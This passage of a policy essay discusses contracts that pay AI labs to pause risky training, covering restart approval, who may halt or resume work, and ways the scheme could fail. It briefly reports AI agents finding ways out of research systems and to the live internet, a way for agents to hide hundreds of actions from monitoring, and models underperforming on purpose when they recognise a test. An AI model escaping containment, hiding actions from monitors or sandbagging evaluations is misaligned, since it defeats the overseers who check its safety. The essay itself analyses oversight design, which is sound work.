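The contract also has to cover a pause that becomes permanent. At the halfway point, the lab has collected $600 million of its ordinary fee. If it would lose the other $600 million when the project closed, it would have a strong reason to argue that the model was safe. If the government would pay the full $600 million without the remaining work being done, the lab might welcome a closure. Paying half of that is a crude compromise, but the lab and the government should agree on some figure before anyone knows the test results.

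### Restarting the work

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. She would require the same approval before and after pretraining, before the project uses the model internally, and before it gives the model more access. She acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so her standard could make a pause very long.

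The pauses of 2026 ended on easier terms. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and some ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. The test was serious, but OpenAI chose it and judged the result. Separately, in a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

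A contract could require the evaluators to confirm each repair and repeat the test that caused the halt. It could also give them a deadline, perhaps 30 days after the lab submits its evidence, so that a small staff doesn't hold up a project for months. If they miss the deadline, the halt should continue at full pay. Otherwise, the project's officials could restart the work by understaffing the evaluators.

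The rules on overruling should make it easier to stop than to restart:

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for up to three days | Any technical employee or evaluator | The evaluators |
| Extend the halt | The evaluators | The board |
| Restart | The board, on the evaluators' advice | The board or the president, by ordering a new halt |
| Change the threshold | The outside expert body | Congress |

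The last column omits the lab's managers and the project's officials, who can argue for a restart but can't order one. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the president order a halt, because a diplomatic crisis that the technical staff know nothing about could be a reason to stop.

### How the design could fail

A lab that earns a standby fee of $50 million a month during a pause may not hurry to solve the problem. NASA's auditors list keeping the workforce longer than planned as one cause of higher costs on the rocket upper stage. The government can require monthly progress on an agreed safety plan and stop the fee if the lab neglects the plan. This monthly review seems better than reducing the fee automatically after three months, which would save money but make the lab more eager to restart just as the easy fixes ran out.

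At $2.7 billion for six months, a full halt costs about $15 million a day, so ten three-day false alarms would cost about $450 million. Punishing people for false alarms would be a mistake, since Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives and left flawed tasks in training. It would be better to keep the first halt short and stop only the affected work. To guard against someone sabotaging the project by claiming a danger, Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A three-day halt costs more but gives evaluators time to run a test.

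The lab could quietly avoid the threshold by testing less or holding the model's score just below it. The standby payment removes most of the contractual reason to do this. Suppose hiding a crossing has a 50 percent chance of discovery, and discovery costs the lab a full year's fee of $600 million. The expected penalty is $300 million, which is too small to deter a lab that would lose $780 million by pausing under the incentive fee. With the standby payment, the lab loses no fee by pausing, so even a small chance of discovery makes hiding the worse choice. Commercial losses from pausing could still make hiding the better choice. A model might also recognize a test and underperform on purpose, and there is no reliable remedy for that yet.

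*The lab keeps racing with its commercial models.* It could pause the government's model and move the same researchers, with what they have learned, to a model of its own. The government would then pay $2.7 billion, and the lab would still develop the dangerous ability. The halt therefore has to apply to every model the lab trains above the threshold, whoever pays for it. The lab will want much more money to promise this, and a government that won't pay that much should consider a law that binds all labs instead.

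If the government wants speed, the agency that signed the contract can agree with the lab to weaken it. An evaluation body with its own budget would help, as would requiring the agency to report every waiver to Congress with written reasons. A board whose powers come from a statute, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would be harder to ignore than one that exists only in the contract. But if the president and Congress are determined to race, no contract can stop them from changing the rules.

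*Rivals keep going.* According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-month pause could use up half or all of that lead. The government could sign similar contracts with other US labs and pause them together, at a cost of $10.8 billion for four labs of this size, but it can't do the same with foreign labs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The contract can't stop foreign labs from continuing; it can only ensure that the US lab's fee doesn't give it another reason to keep going.

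### Paying labs to change what they work on

A government may not need to stop a lab completely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that, if slowing down becomes necessary, the government first define the point at which AI that automates AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and they want any policy to avoid putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage, which unpaid voluntary pauses are likely to do.

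Moving people could be much cheaper than a full pause. If we take the earlier figure of $6.6 million in yearly revenue per Anthropic employee and assume that half of it is profit, 150 engineers would bring in about $250 million of profit in six months, less than a tenth of the $2.7 billion cost of a full pause. This estimate is rough because average revenue per employee may differ greatly from what a particular engineer adds.

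The government would also have trouble knowing what it had bought. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers without payment from the government, so a subsidy might only cover what a careful lab would have done anyway. A less careful lab could take the money and hire replacements, or let AI agents do the risky research. The contract should therefore limit the computing the lab uses for that research as well as the number of people working on it, because an inspector can check computing use more easily than a researcher's intentions.

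Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers legislation. His five principles include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and he would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he recommends labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, which UNN attributes to competition and investor pressure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

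A law requiring labs to pause would cost the government little and would reach labs that refuse government contracts. But each lab would bear its own losses from pausing, so it would still have a reason to avoid finding that it had crossed a threshold. Paying labs to pause addresses this problem directly, but only for the labs that sign a contract. The two approaches work better together, with a law that requires every lab to halt at the same threshold and a contract that covers the cost for the lab doing the government's work.
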